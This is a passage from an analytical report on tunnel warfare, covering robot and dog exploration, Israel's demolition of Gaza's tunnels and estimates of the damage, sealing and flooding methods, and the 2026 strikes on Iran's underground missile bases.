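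Relay radios helped less than the teams had hoped. CERBERUS dropped only three of the eight it carried, partly because its robots could manage without them and partly because the supervisor was too busy to place them. CSIRO Data61 had software to drop relays automatically but left it off because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) reports that in an earlier round, a CTU-CRAS-NORLAB robot snapped off all its relays on a tight turn because the team had forgotten to include them in the software's model of the robot's shape. The team's drones also failed to get through doors.

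False alarms took up much of the supervisors' time. CSIRO Data61's robots sent 203 reports of objects during the final, and 174 of them were wrong. One CERBERUS robot sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes because the team had set its alarm threshold too low. The supervisor had to work through the backlog while directing the other robots, and he scored no points for 18 minutes.

More human control would not have solved every problem. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions modelled on the challenge, some with an operator and some without. Robots failed in both kinds of mission, and operators sometimes couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do.

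### What has improved since

Navigation now needs much less computing power. MARBLE's computers drew up to 425 watts, a heavy load for a robot's battery. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) describes a legged robot that navigates on a single low-power processor, without a graphics chip or machine learning. However, the robot was built for repeated trips between set points in a working mine, which is easier than exploring an unknown tunnel.

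*RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) also addresses the trade-off between exploring and reporting. A drone scouts ahead of a ground robot and chooses where to transmit by weighing the predicted signal and the size of the message against the effort of going back. The robots travelled shorter distances than with standard methods. The radio model was based on measurements from real equipment, but the caves were simulated.

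Robots could also stay underground longer if other robots brought them power. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) proposes a mining fleet in which one robot explores, two others place and operate a drill, and a fourth delivers batteries and water. The robots would coordinate without satellite positioning, wireless networks or a central controller.

These advances address battery life and lost contact, two of the main weaknesses in 2021. They are weaker evidence of how robots would perform in a defended tunnel, because nobody in a mine or a simulated cave is trying to shoot the robot, cut its cable or shut it in.

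### Cameras, robots and dogs in Gaza

Israeli forces send people in last. Yahalom, a special engineering unit that Israel set up in 1995 to deal with tunnels, takes charge of the detailed search. The U.S. Army's study of the war describes the sequence:

1. Troops secure the area, and bomb-disposal teams remove explosives around the entrance.
2. Soldiers lower cameras and report the tunnel's size, construction and direction.
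3. Yahalom sends in ground robots and dogs to find traps and obstacles and confirm the layout.
4. Engineers may then enter to look for hostages, Hamas leaders and intelligence.

The robots carry swivelling cameras, mapping equipment and gas detectors that can test the air before a dog or a person goes in. The engineers bring breathing gear, shields, breaching tools and guns with suppressors.

The dogs come from Oketz, the Israeli military's canine unit. They can get past obstacles in poor light, attack fighters, and smell explosives that a camera would miss. A dog can also find its way back without a radio link or map. Handlers fit it with a camera because it can't describe what it has seen.

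In August 2026 an Oketz dog led troops to a tunnel full of rockets in southern Gaza, according to i24NEWS's *Oketz dog leads IDF troops to rocket-filled Hamas tunnel in southern Gaza* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF paratroopers explode rocket-filled terror tunnel in Gaza* reports that the Israeli military released body-camera footage from the dog showing dozens of munitions, and that paratroopers blew up the tunnel. The case shows how useful a dog can be, but armies are more likely to publicize successful searches than failed ones.

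Eyal Zamir, the head of the Israeli military, has said his forces frequently use robots in battle to reduce the risk to soldiers. The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat* adds that the military has discussed sending special robots ahead of soldiers into tunnels and homes that may be booby-trapped. This suggests that robots do not yet always go in first.

### Fibre-guided drones in Ukraine

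Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly small attack drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unspools behind them. They adopted these drones mainly because jamming can't break the link, but the fibre also works inside a basement or dugout where radio would fail.

Fibre-optic drones are better suited to attacking a position near an open entrance than to exploring a network. Such an attack is usually one-way, so the pilot doesn't have to bring the drone back along its fibre. In a long tunnel the fibre would drag around every corner, and a closed door would stop the drone. A drone that explodes at the first bend may kill the people there, but the rest of the tunnel would remain unsearched.

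### Whether machines can clear a network alone

Machines and dogs have made the first entry less dangerous. If a trap destroys a robot, the army loses equipment instead of a soldier, and the engineers who follow know more about what is ahead. The size of the benefit is unclear, because neither Zamir's remarks nor the U.S. Army's account compares casualties with and without robots.

There is no well-documented case of machines alone clearing a large, defended tunnel network. Most exploration robots can find defenders, weapons and traps but can't remove them. Tranzatto and colleagues acknowledge that their winning robots had little or no ability to move obstacles. An army could give a robot an arm or a weapon, but somebody would still have to deal with jammed doors, people who want to surrender and hostages who need help.

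Even the search would be slow and incomplete. Gaza's network is 560 kilometres long, about 620 times the length of the DARPA course. At an hour per 900 metres, one team of robots would need 26 days of continuous work to search it, even if the team never lost a robot and soldiers had already found every tunnel. The best teams in 2021 also missed 17 of the 40 objects, and in a real tunnel any missed object might be a bomb. Newer robots would probably do better.

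## Demolishing the tunnels under Gaza

Israel wants to destroy Gaza's tunnels as well as search them, so that Hamas cannot use them again after its troops leave. More than three years after entering Gaza, Israeli ground forces are still finding tunnels and blowing them up.

### Many networks in one

The U.S. Army's study repeats the most common estimate of 350 to 450 miles (560 to 720 kilometres) of tunnel and 5,700 shafts, or about one shaft for every 100 to 125 metres.

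Both numbers are uncertain. Lieutenant Colonel Y., who heads the underground branch of Israel's Southern Command, says in Israel Hayom's *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* that the number of shafts troops have probed and marked is closer to tens of thousands than to a few thousand. The network may therefore be larger than the published estimates, but not every shaft led to a tunnel. The first brigade to cross the border fence blew up two shafts and announced that it had destroyed a tunnel, but Y. says the shafts belonged to agricultural pumps.

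Hamas built the shallow tunnels for fighting. They run between buildings, and some have side branches where fighters store weapons. The deeper tunnels are larger and better built, with command posts, sleeping quarters and weapons stores. Some bunkers are more than 200 feet (60 metres) down. Israeli engineers have found an explosives workshop 30 metres underground, a tunnel in Gaza City with a lift, and a six-metre-wide tunnel in the north that vehicles drive through.

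Each Hamas company, battalion and brigade had its own tunnels, and only some of these connected to the tunnels of neighbouring units, according to the Modern War Institute. The Japanese caves on Okinawa had the same weakness, but in Gaza communication links often connected tunnels that had no passage between them. A few long tunnels also ran under the river basin in central Gaza and connected the north of the territory with the south.

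Some analysts put the total cost of building the tunnels at over $1 billion. At Hamas's reported $275,000 per kilometre for a standard tunnel, even 720 kilometres would cost only about $200 million. If both figures are right, the deeper tunnels must have cost many times more than the standard ones. This is possible because Hamas reportedly spent $90 million on three dozen tunnels in 2014, or $2.5 million each.

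### From avoiding tunnels to fighting inside them

Before the war, Israel left tunnels mainly to specialists and sent regular troops underground only as a last resort. Yahalom, its special engineering unit, had grown to brigade size and spent decades developing equipment for the job.

Israel also relied on bombing. After a short war in 2021, it said its aircraft had destroyed more than 100 kilometres of tunnel. Yahya Sinwar, then the leader of Hamas in Gaza, claimed that the network was 500 kilometres long and that Israel had damaged about 3 percent of it, which would be about 15 kilometres. Nobody verified Sinwar's figures, but the historian Guy Aviad told The Media Line that the next war proved Israel had fallen far short of what it announced.

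When ground forces entered Gaza in 2023, the army attached small Yahalom squads to as many advancing units as it could. Troops who found a shaft secured it and waited for a squad to arrive. This was slow and dangerous, and in early November a booby-trapped entrance killed five soldiers. The army therefore taught regular soldiers to recognize shafts, secure them and begin investigating them. It also placed detachments of Yahalom and naval commandos directly under brigade commanders, so that one officer controlled the troops above and below ground and could keep them from shooting at each other.

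Brigadier General Dan Goldfus's division entered Khan Yunis, a city in southern Gaza, in late 2023. Until then, Hamas fighters had used each tunnel for as long as they could, then booby-trapped it and fallen back to another. Goldfus had his soldiers study the local tunnels in detail. He then sent special forces and engineers into uncleared tunnels while other brigades attacked the same Hamas units on the surface.

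John Spencer of the Modern War Institute says this was the first time in modern urban warfare that an army had manoeuvred above and below ground at once, and that other Israeli units adopted the method. He does not compare casualties or the speed of the advance with those of other divisions, so it is hard to tell how much the change achieved. He also says that even Goldfus's division could not solve the problem of destroying the tunnels afterwards.

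The army then had to learn to hold the ground it cleared. *Gaza after two years* (2025), by ACLED, an organization that records political violence, describes an Israeli operation in northern Gaza from October 2024 to January 2025 in which Hamas regrouped in cleared areas and killed more than 50 soldiers. American troops had the same trouble at Cu Chi, where they raided the tunnels and left. After fighting resumed in March 2025, Israel stopped withdrawing from the ground it took, and by September it held more than 75 percent of Gaza. This gave its engineers time to demolish tunnels, at least until the troops withdrew behind the Yellow Line under the ceasefire of October 2025.

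### One demolition, from the shaft to the charge

Before demolishing a tunnel, engineers search it with cameras, robots and dogs. They also knock on the walls, because a hollow sound may reveal another passage behind the concrete. Lieutenant Colonel D., a company commander in Yahalom, says finding these passages helped the army see how tunnels connected. It could then cut the network from north to south and from east to west, so that Hamas could not move reinforcements through it.

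The engineers next choose a method that suits the tunnel's depth, its blast doors, the soil and the buildings above. Bulldozers can dig up or crush a shallow tunnel, but other troops have to guard the drivers while they work. A bunker-busting bomb can break a fortified section. Engineers also block passages with concrete or foam, and they have tried flooding tunnels with seawater, with little success. To destroy an entire tunnel, they need to place explosives all the way along it.

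The Modern War Institute describes two ways of placing explosives in a tunnel. In the first, engineers drill holes from the surface every 650 feet (200 metres) and pump in liquid explosive, using 12 tons per kilometre. In the second, they carry about 15 tons per kilometre into a tunnel they have already cleared. If each soldier could carry 25 kilograms, the second method would take 600 loads per kilometre. With only one usable entrance, the average load would travel 500 metres through a narrow passage.

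Lieutenant Colonel R., who commands an engineering battalion, told Israel Hayom that his men spent two days preparing a tunnel so that they could pump in a substance he did not name. They spent most of that time inside, without ventilation.

Explosives soon ran short. At 15 tons per kilometre, destroying 560 kilometres of tunnel would take 8,400 tons of explosives. Engineers supplemented their liquid and military-grade explosives with anti-tank mines and other munitions, some of them captured from Hamas, which they strung together along the tunnels. Spencer concluded that Israel probably had neither enough explosives nor enough time to destroy every tunnel.

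After the blast, the engineers cannot easily check the result. "Underground, you have no real sense of whether you accomplished the mission," Y. said. His branch learns partly by waiting to see what Hamas does next.

The slowest demolition on record was of a tunnel in southern Gaza, 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) long, with sleeping quarters and weapons stores. JNS's *IDF completes year-long effort to destroy southern Gaza terror tunnel route* (2026) reports that Yahalom and an armoured brigade's combat team took a year to destroy it, an average of 11 metres a day. According to Y., Hamas dug 6 to 11 metres a day before the war, so a single crew could have dug a tunnel about as fast as the army destroyed this one.

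The army did not explain why the work took so long, and other tunnels have taken much less time. R. said that one of his company commanders had destroyed a kilometre and a half in a single day. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because R. did not say how long his men had already spent finding the tunnel, searching it and loading it with explosives. Fighting may also have interrupted the year-long job, most of which took place before the ceasefire.

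### Estimates of the damage

Israel has not published a full survey of the damage, so most estimates come from ministers, officers or unnamed officials. Israel Hayom's *WSJ* summarizes the earliest estimate in the table, which American and Israeli officials gave to the Wall Street Journal. Middle East Eye's *Israel estimates 'only a quarter of Hamas tunnels destroyed' since war began* (2025) reports an estimate that security officials gave to the Israeli outlet Mako. The most recent estimate came from Defence Minister Israel Katz and was reported by the Israeli news site Ynet (2026).

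| Date | Whose estimate | Share destroyed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | American and Israeli officials | about 20% (80% "intact") | all of Gaza |
| April 2025 | Israeli security officials | 25% | all of Gaza |
| October 2025 | Katz | about 40% (60% still existing) | all of Gaza |
| February 2026 | Lieutenant Colonel Y. | perhaps 50% or more | not stated |
| July 2026 | Katz | 83% | Israeli-held part |

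Y.'s estimate is the vaguest. He said that damage becomes significant once it reaches 50 percent, and then that Israel had inflicted significant damage. He seems to have meant that the damage had reached at least 50 percent, but he avoided saying so.

The estimates disagree partly because nobody knows the network's total length. The officials quoted in January 2024 assumed 300 miles (480 kilometres). Destroying 140 kilometres would remove 29 percent of a network that long, 25 percent of a 560-kilometre network and 19 percent of a 720-kilometre one. The percentage can even fall while demolition continues, if searchers find enough previously uncounted tunnels.

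The officials also used different words for the damage. A tunnel that is no longer "intact" may have one collapsed section, and Aviad points out that Hamas can bypass or repair such damage during a lull. Y. spoke of infrastructure that Israel had "handled", which could include tunnels it had blocked.

Katz's 60 percent figure referred to all of Gaza, while his 83 percent figure left out the part that Hamas controls. The boundary of the Israeli-held area has also moved. JNS put that area at about half of Gaza in January 2026. In July the army told ministers it controlled about 70 percent, according to Israel National News' *IDF to Cabinet* (2026), and in September Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said 60 percent. Whenever the troops advance, they take over tunnels that haven't been demolished, so the share destroyed in their area can drop suddenly.

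Katz also had different reasons for giving the two figures. In October 2025 he argued that the army should make tunnels its main task in the Israeli-held area, and a large number of surviving tunnels supported that argument. In July 2026 he described the army's progress at a meeting to mark 1,000 days since the Hamas attack.

### How long the rest would take

The army also publishes counts in kilometres, which are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the unknown total. On 2 September 2026 it said its soldiers had demolished 26 kilometres of tunnel east of the Yellow Line since the ceasefire began on 10 October 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), an average of about 2.4 kilometres a month.

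If half of a 560-kilometre network remains, destroying those 280 kilometres at 2.4 kilometres a month would take 117 months, or almost ten years. If Katz was right in October 2025 that 60 percent remained, the job would have taken nearly twelve years from then, or fifteen if the network was 720 kilometres long.

This calculation assumes that the army keeps working at the same speed, that Hamas digs no new tunnels, and that engineers can reach every tunnel. The last assumption is false while the ceasefire line holds. Aviad said in October 2025 that many of the remaining tunnels lay under Gaza City and the central areas, where Israel had not carried out sustained ground operations. Much of that area is now on Hamas's side of the line.

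The speed could change. Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) reports that one division neutralized about 8 kilometres of tunnel in northern Gaza in the four months to mid-October, or 2 kilometres a month. If other divisions matched that, the army would be working much faster than its average since the ceasefire. But "neutralized" may be a looser standard than "demolished".

The wartime estimates imply much faster demolition. The estimated share of tunnels destroyed rose from 25 percent in April 2025 to about 40 percent in October, which in a 560-kilometre network would be 84 kilometres in six months, or 14 kilometres a month. Some slowdown after the ceasefire is unsurprising, because Israel had held more of Gaza during the fighting and had been demolishing buildings and tunnels on a huge scale. But a rate six times higher suggests that the two estimates did not measure quite the same thing.

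In December 2026 the Israeli army said its troops had destroyed about 60 kilometres of underground routes during the fighting in and around Khan Yunis, according to *60 km of tunnels, over 550 launch sites* (Kempinski, 2026). That is roughly a tenth of the usual estimate for all of Gaza. Adding these 60 kilometres to the 26 would be wrong, because the Khan Yunis count covers earlier fighting and some tunnels may appear in both. All the counts come from the army, and nobody outside it has checked them.

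### Rebuilding under the ceasefire

Hamas is repairing tunnels while Israel demolishes them. The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REARMING* reports that Nickolay Mladenov told the UN Security Council in August 2026 that Hamas was rebuilding tunnels. Mladenov is the Gaza representative of the Board of Peace, which President Trump set up to oversee the ceasefire plan. In November, Israel's Channel 12 reported that Hamas was working close to Israeli positions along the Yellow Line and had pointed cameras at the troops there, according to The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REBUILDING*.

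Israel's engineers demolished an average of about 80 metres of tunnel a day between the ceasefire and September 2026. At the pre-war pace, 7 to 13 Hamas crews could have dug that much each day. Y. said in February that Hamas was now digging by hand and much more slowly, so it probably isn't replacing everything it loses. But Hamas doesn't need to replace it all, because digging around a short collapse can reopen a much longer stretch.

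Whole neighbourhoods are now rubble, which makes tunnel digging harder to detect. Y. asked how anyone could tell whether a man clearing sand was starting a tunnel or salvaging belongings from his ruined house.

On 18 November 2026 Israeli tanks crossed the Yellow Line into central Gaza to destroy a tunnel. In the Reuters report *Israel says it concludes Gaza tank raid*, al-Mughrabi (2026) calls it the most prominent ground incursion across the line since the ceasefire began. The tanks drove down the main north-south road, and about 6,000 people left the area that day, according to the Hamas-run government media office. Ynet reported that the operation lasted more than 12 hours.

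The army said the tunnel ran beneath the Yellow Line and connected Hamas positions in central Gaza's refugee camps with the area around the line, where Hamas could use it to attack Israeli troops. It had also detected attempts to restore the tunnel and called them a breach of the ceasefire. According to the statement, which Ynet published on 19 November, the army destroyed only a section. The troops then withdrew, leaving Hamas in control of the western end. They may have to return if Hamas digs around the destroyed section.

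### What Hamas can still do with the rest

Some Israeli officers argue that the network no longer works as Hamas intended, however much of it survives. Y. said the army had concentrated on the junctions between battalions and brigades, the command centres, the weapons workshops and the tunnels leading towards Israel. A fighter can no longer go down a shaft in Gaza City and come up in Rafah, at the southern end of the territory, so he has to travel part of the way above ground. Spencer similarly argues that Israel needs to destroy the cross-border, long-distance and command tunnels, but not the hundreds or thousands of short ones that connect buildings.

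Fighting declined in 2025. ACLED found that Palestinian armed groups fought about 65 percent fewer battles with Israeli forces between mid-March and mid-September than in the six months before the ceasefire of January 2025. Attacks with explosives and other remote weapons fell by only about 35 percent. The loss of tunnels is one possible reason for the decline, but Hamas had also decided to avoid battles and moved most of its fighters out of Israeli-held areas to preserve them.

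Yehuda Kfir, an engineer who specializes in underground warfare, thinks the percentages distract from the more important question of what Hamas is doing with the tunnels Israel has not found. A short tunnel may be enough for an ambush or a kidnapping. ACLED records ambushes from the surviving tunnels in 2025, and that August Hamas attacked an Israeli position in Khan Yunis with heavy weapons and tried to take captives. In January 2026, six fighters came out of a shaft in Israeli-held Rafah and exchanged fire with troops.

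The two views are mostly about different kinds of war. Israel has probably destroyed enough tunnels to prevent Hamas from moving large units underground and commanding them as an army. But the short tunnels that Spencer would leave alone are the ones most useful to guerrillas. Even if Katz's 83 percent is accurate, and the Israeli side originally had half of a 560-kilometre network, nearly 50 kilometres would remain there.

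Y. accepts much of this. In February he judged that Hamas was deterred, but he thought it was digging to capture a soldier, which would put Israel "back to square one". He said he did not want a single metre of working tunnel in the Israeli-held area.

### Where disarmament stands

Israel can reach most of the tunnels on Hamas's side of the line only if it resumes the war or Hamas gives them up. In July 2026 Hamas and the Board of Peace signed a 15-point framework for disarming Hamas and the other armed groups in Gaza. The framework had made little progress by late November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*. The Board blamed Netanyahu as well as Hamas. Its adviser Josh Gruenbaum said the process needed an international force and a local police force in place, and that Israel had not signed the agreement under which the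 international troops would operate.

On 29 November Israel approved what it called an initial pilot deployment of that force. Al-Monitor's *Israel approves 'pilot' deployment of Gaza stabilisation force* (2026) reports that Israel described the goal as disarming Hamas, although the ceasefire plan also gives the force other tasks, such as helping with aid deliveries and training police. Hamas responded the next day by calling for a "genuine ceasefire", according to AP's *Hamas calls for 'genuine ceasefire' in Gaza* (2026). *Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Hamas also reaffirmed its commitment to the disarmament proposal and accused Israel of continuing to violate the ceasefire.

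The American general commanding the force said on 3 December that up to 500 personnel would enter Gaza within 60 days (Cornwell, 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). They will deploy to the Israeli-held area, where Katz says most of the tunnels are already gone.

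## Sealing entrances and flooding passages

Blowing up a tunnel along its whole length takes more time and explosives than most attackers have. They can more quickly seal the entrances, or flood the passages in the hope of making them unusable, and neither requires soldiers to go far underground. But both methods leave most of the tunnel intact, so the result depends on how fast people can dig or drain their way back in.

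On Iwo Jima and Okinawa, American troops closed caves with explosives and then held the ground above them. An attacker who closes entrances from the air has no troops there to stop the defenders from reopening them with a bulldozer.

### How long an entrance stays shut

Suppose that a bomb buries an entrance and the defenders need D hours to dig it out. The entrance then stays open for R hours, until the attacker strikes again. If this cycle repeats, the entrance is shut for this share of the time:

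D / (D + R)

If defenders take 48 hours to dig out an entrance and the next bomb lands 48 hours after it reopens, the entrance is shut half the time. To keep it shut 90 percent of the time, the attacker has to strike again within about 5 hours of its reopening. The table gives the longest delay the attacker can allow for each of three digging times.

| Time to dig out | Shut 50% of the time | Shut 90% of the time | Shut 99% of the time |
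|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 48 hours | 48 hours | 5.3 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1 week | 1 week | 19 hours | 1.7 hours |

These figures cover a single entrance and assume that every strike closes it, which favors the attacker. If a base has five entrances, each shut 90 percent of the time independently of the others, all five are shut at once only 59 percent of the time. To keep the whole base closed 90 percent of the time, the attacker would have to hit each entrance within about an hour of its reopening.

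An attacker can improve its odds by bombing the excavators, which increases D, or by keeping armed drones overhead, which can cut R to minutes. But even a short opening may be enough for the defenders, because five hours is a long time for a crew that only has to drive a missile launcher out, fire and drive back.

### The campaign against Iran's missile bases

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's underground missile bases from 28 February 2026 until the ceasefire of 8 April (7 April in Washington). Iran has dozens of these bases, many deep inside mountains. Most of their missiles are launched from trucks, which have to come outside to fire.

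A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima describes the method used in the first week. Heavy bombers struck the entrances and the roads outside. Slow surveillance aircraft and armed drones could then circle over some of the bases because most of Iran's air defences had already been knocked out, and the attackers struck again when they saw activity. Analysts said the attackers concentrated on surface targets because there were so many bases and the United States had few bombs able to reach the facilities below.

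Satellite photographs showed some clear successes. Near Shiraz, in the south, strikes destroyed several launchers that had left a tunnel and entered a canyon, before they could fire. An entrance north of Tabriz appeared to have collapsed by 1 March. At Isfahan, debris from bunker-busting bombs lay around two sets of entrances, but Sam Lair, a missile researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, could not tell whether the entrances had collapsed.

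CNN's study of satellite images found that the strikes had hit 77 percent of the visible entrances and that digging equipment was on site within about two days. GDN Online's summary of the study's findings from late May said that American and Israeli aircraft often bombed that equipment, but the Iranians kept digging and kept firing missiles, though at a much lower rate than before.

The study counted 69 struck entrances at 18 bases. If each took 48 hours to dig out, keeping all of them shut 90 percent of the time would have required about 31 successful strikes a day, or more than 1,200 over the 40-day campaign, in addition to strikes on launchers, roads, factories and other targets. Timur Kadyshev, a missile expert at the University of Hamburg, told CNN that the attackers used very expensive weapons while "the recovery is very low tech — it's just bulldozers", Gulf News reported.

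The real digging time is uncertain. Residents of Kermanshah province, in the west, told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that Iran often launched missiles from a site only a few hours after it was bombed. Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran's missile force at Sciences Po in Paris, said in the same report that the explanation could be fast digging, quick repairs to launch equipment, or decoys that had drawn the bombs. A base with several entrances could also have used one that the attackers had missed. Residents who see a missile rise from behind a mountain usually can't tell which tunnel it came from.

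### Suppression and survival

American and Israeli commanders saw the fall in launches as the best evidence of success. Iran fired more than 500 missiles in less than a week, but U.S. Central Command said the rate dropped by 86 percent in the first four days. Lair told the Financial Times that Iranian fire eventually fell to a few dozen missiles a day, which he took as a sign that the suppression had an effect.

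Blocked entrances were only one possible reason for the drop in Iranian missile fire. The attackers had also destroyed launchers in the open, and Iran may have been saving its most powerful missiles in case the government was about to fall. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organization CNA, said the bases near Iran's western border were easier to suppress because drones could wait overhead for launchers to emerge. Suppressing bases deeper inside the country required continuous operations that were harder to sustain. If he is right, aircraft did more to keep launchers inside than the blocked entrances did.

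On the other reading, the bases worked as Iran intended. If about 70 percent of its missiles survived, as the CIA estimated, bombing destroyed less than 30 percent, because the missing missiles included those Iran had fired. A person close to the Iranian government claimed that bombers could do little to facilities more than 70 metres down. He had an interest in saying so, but independent experts similarly told CNN that strikes at ground level probably did little damage to missiles stored deep below.

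Lair reconciles the two readings by looking at different periods. The campaign kept most of Iran's missiles out of the fighting for several weeks, but the tunnels preserved them for later use. That outcome favors the attacker if the missiles' absence decides the war, or if troops or a settlement deal with the stockpile while it is trapped. Neither happened in Iran. Lair told CNN that burying the missiles was a tactical success that could still end in strategic failure.

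### How quickly the entrances reopened

Digging sped up once the bombing stopped. On 10 April, two days into the ceasefire, satellites photographed people clearing debris from a tunnel entrance south of Tabriz, Ynetnews reported. At Dezful, in the southwest, four of five entrances were open by 12 May, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026). CNN found that Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 struck entrances by late May. It had also filled almost all the craters in the roads and repaved the roads at two bases.

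Iran dug out some of the 50 reopened entrances during the war. If it had reopened all of them after the ceasefire, it would have averaged nearly one a day. The 19 entrances still blocked may not have mattered much, because a base with one clear entrance can still move its missiles out, though more slowly.

Alma Center's *Major Iranian Ballistic Missile Bases Sustain Critical Damage in Latest 48 Hours* (2026) shows how the cycle of sealing and reopening tunnels can repeat at one site. Israel bombed the tunnel entrances at Kermanshah North during its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. In the opening days of the 2026 war, strikes hit the entrances again and destroyed the whole support site outside. By July, crews were repairing roads and reopening tunnels at a base near Kermanshah, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months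 of airstrikes* (2026). Israeli military officials quoted in the article said many strikes had only collapsed entrances, so Iran could recover the weapons behind them.

A defender may close its own entrances. Before the 2026 war, Iran buried the tunnel entrances at one of its nuclear sites, according to L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* (2026). Soil in the entrance can absorb a blast and slow a raiding party. This suits a site whose contents can stay buried for months, but the crew of a missile base has to clear the entrances before it can fire.

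### Renewed strikes and new digging

The ceasefire ended in July, when fighting resumed despite an interim deal the United States and Iran had signed in June. *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) reports that the twelfth night of strikes was completed on 22 July and that the targets included missile and drone storage. The military's statement did not mention tunnel entrances. *Conflict With Iran* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) records a pause in late July and further exchanges by September, when Jordan said it had intercepted 18 ballistic missiles during an Iranian attack on an American base there.

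By November, Iran was also digging in new places. Sardarizadeh, Garman and Murphy (2026), in *Las imágenes satelitales que muestran obras de construcción cerca de las bases*, reported major excavation near missile sites at Karaj and Shahroud and signs of repair at at least 12 other military sites. To Lair, the Karaj images appeared to show a new entrance to an underground facility. Sean O'Connor, an analyst at the intelligence firm Janes, considered a decoy unlikely because it would cost a lot and achieve little. Each extra entrance makes a base harder to seal. If each entrance is independently shut 90 percent of the time, adding a sixth to a base with five reduces the time the whole base is closed from 59 percent to 53 percent.

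The size of the surviving arsenal is harder to establish. Experts told CNN in May that about 1,000 missiles remained in the underground bases. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that in November American officials put the total at 1,500 to 2,500, and that even the lower figure was more than half the estimated pre-war stock. The officials called this a low-confidence assessment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

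New production cannot explain the whole difference. At the reported capacity of about 50 missiles a month, Iran could have built around 300 between late May and mid-November, but it also fired some during that time. The May estimate may have left out missiles stored elsewhere. According to intelligence assessments reported in South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026), Iran probably also added Russian-made weapons during the truce. The November figure therefore measures what Iran could fire by then and overstates how much of the original stock survived the bombing.

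### Concrete, earth and foam in Gaza

Israeli troops in Gaza can reach tunnel entrances on foot, so they can seal them with materials that are harder to remove than rubble. They choose between faster methods and more permanent ones.

Earth is the fastest material for sealing an entrance. A bulldozer can push sand into a shaft in minutes, and the sand is free, but a crew with shovels can dig it out. Expanding foam is light enough for soldiers to carry. In one reported design, a plastic container holds two liquids separated by a barrier. A soldier removes the barrier and throws the container into the tunnel, where the liquids mix, expand and harden across the passage. The device needs no explosive and can stop fighters from coming up behind an advancing unit. However, it blocks only a short length of tunnel, and hardened foam is much easier to cut than concrete.

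Concrete lasts longest but is heavy. A 10-metre plug in a passage 2 metres high and 1 metre wide takes 20 cubic metres, which is about 48 tons, or three loads for an ordinary mixer truck. Filling a kilometre of the same passage would take 250 truckloads. Pouring just 10 cubic metres into each of the commonly estimated 5,700 shafts would take more than 7,000. The trucks would also have to drive through ruined streets within range of Hamas fighters.

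Even a strong concrete plug does not help much if the ground beside it is soft. Hamas crews can dig around it through the sand, as they can around a collapsed section, unless Israeli troops stay nearby or sensors detect the work.

In Iran, digging around a collapsed entrance could mean cutting through granite, but the crews only had to clear loose rubble. A granite tunnel sealed with a long concrete plug would be far harder to reopen, but attackers would have to capture the entrance before pouring the concrete.

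Israel has also tried to block tunnels along a whole border. In 2021 it finished a barrier about 65 kilometres long around Gaza, with an underground concrete wall and sensors to detect digging. Israel then did not need to find each tunnel, because any tunnel into its territory would have to get past the wall. The underground wall may have worked, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas's fighters broke through the barrier above ground and flew over it.

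### Why seawater did not fill Gaza's tunnels

Israel pumped seawater into some of Gaza's tunnels during the first winter of the war, and its military confirmed this in January 2024. Water can reach passages that soldiers have not seen, but the flooding achieved little, mainly because the water did not stay where engineers pumped it.

A kilometre of tunnel 2 metres high and 1 metre wide holds 2,000 cubic metres of water. Its floor, walls and roof have a combined area of 6,000 square metres. If the tunnel has no lining and the surrounding sand lets water through at 0.1 millimetres a second, which is plausible for clean sand, a full tunnel would lose 0.6 cubic metres a second. At that rate it would drain in about 56 minutes, but it would actually take longer because less of the wall is wet as the level falls.

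Pumps would have to deliver 2,160 cubic metres of water an hour, most of an Olympic swimming pool, to keep this kilometre full. A 560-kilometre network would need 1.2 million cubic metres an hour. These figures depend heavily on the ground. In dense clay that passes water 100,000 times more slowly, the same kilometre of tunnel would take more than ten years to drain by seepage alone.

Many of Hamas's tunnels have concrete linings, which slow the leak. If a lining let through only a tenth as much water as bare sand, the tunnel would take nine hours to drain and the pumps could be ten times smaller. But the builders had also prepared the better tunnels for water, with drains to carry it away and blast doors that could hold it back, so engineers might fill one compartment and leave the next dry. The water bends at Cu Chi had a similar effect.

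Slopes also limit how far the water spreads. If a tunnel 2 metres high rises 1 metre for every 100 metres of length, water that reaches the roof at the low end covers the floor for only 200 metres. The engineers can push the water higher only if it doesn't escape through a shaft or side passage. A pump at one shaft also can't flood the many tunnels that aren't connected to that shaft.

Flooding could still ruin supplies, electrical equipment and the floor of a low passage, and it might force fighters to leave for a while. As with functional defeat by bombing, the effect lasts only until people repair the damage. Flooding works best against a compact site in ground that drains slowly, with pumps that the attacker can disable, and Gaza has none of these features.

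### Egypt's flooding at Rafah

Egypt had earlier used water against the smuggling tunnels beneath its border with Gaza at Rafah. It put sewage into some of them in 2013, and in 2015 it began pumping Mediterranean seawater into the ground along the border. Tunnels caved in, and smugglers who tried to keep theirs open had to repair them repeatedly.

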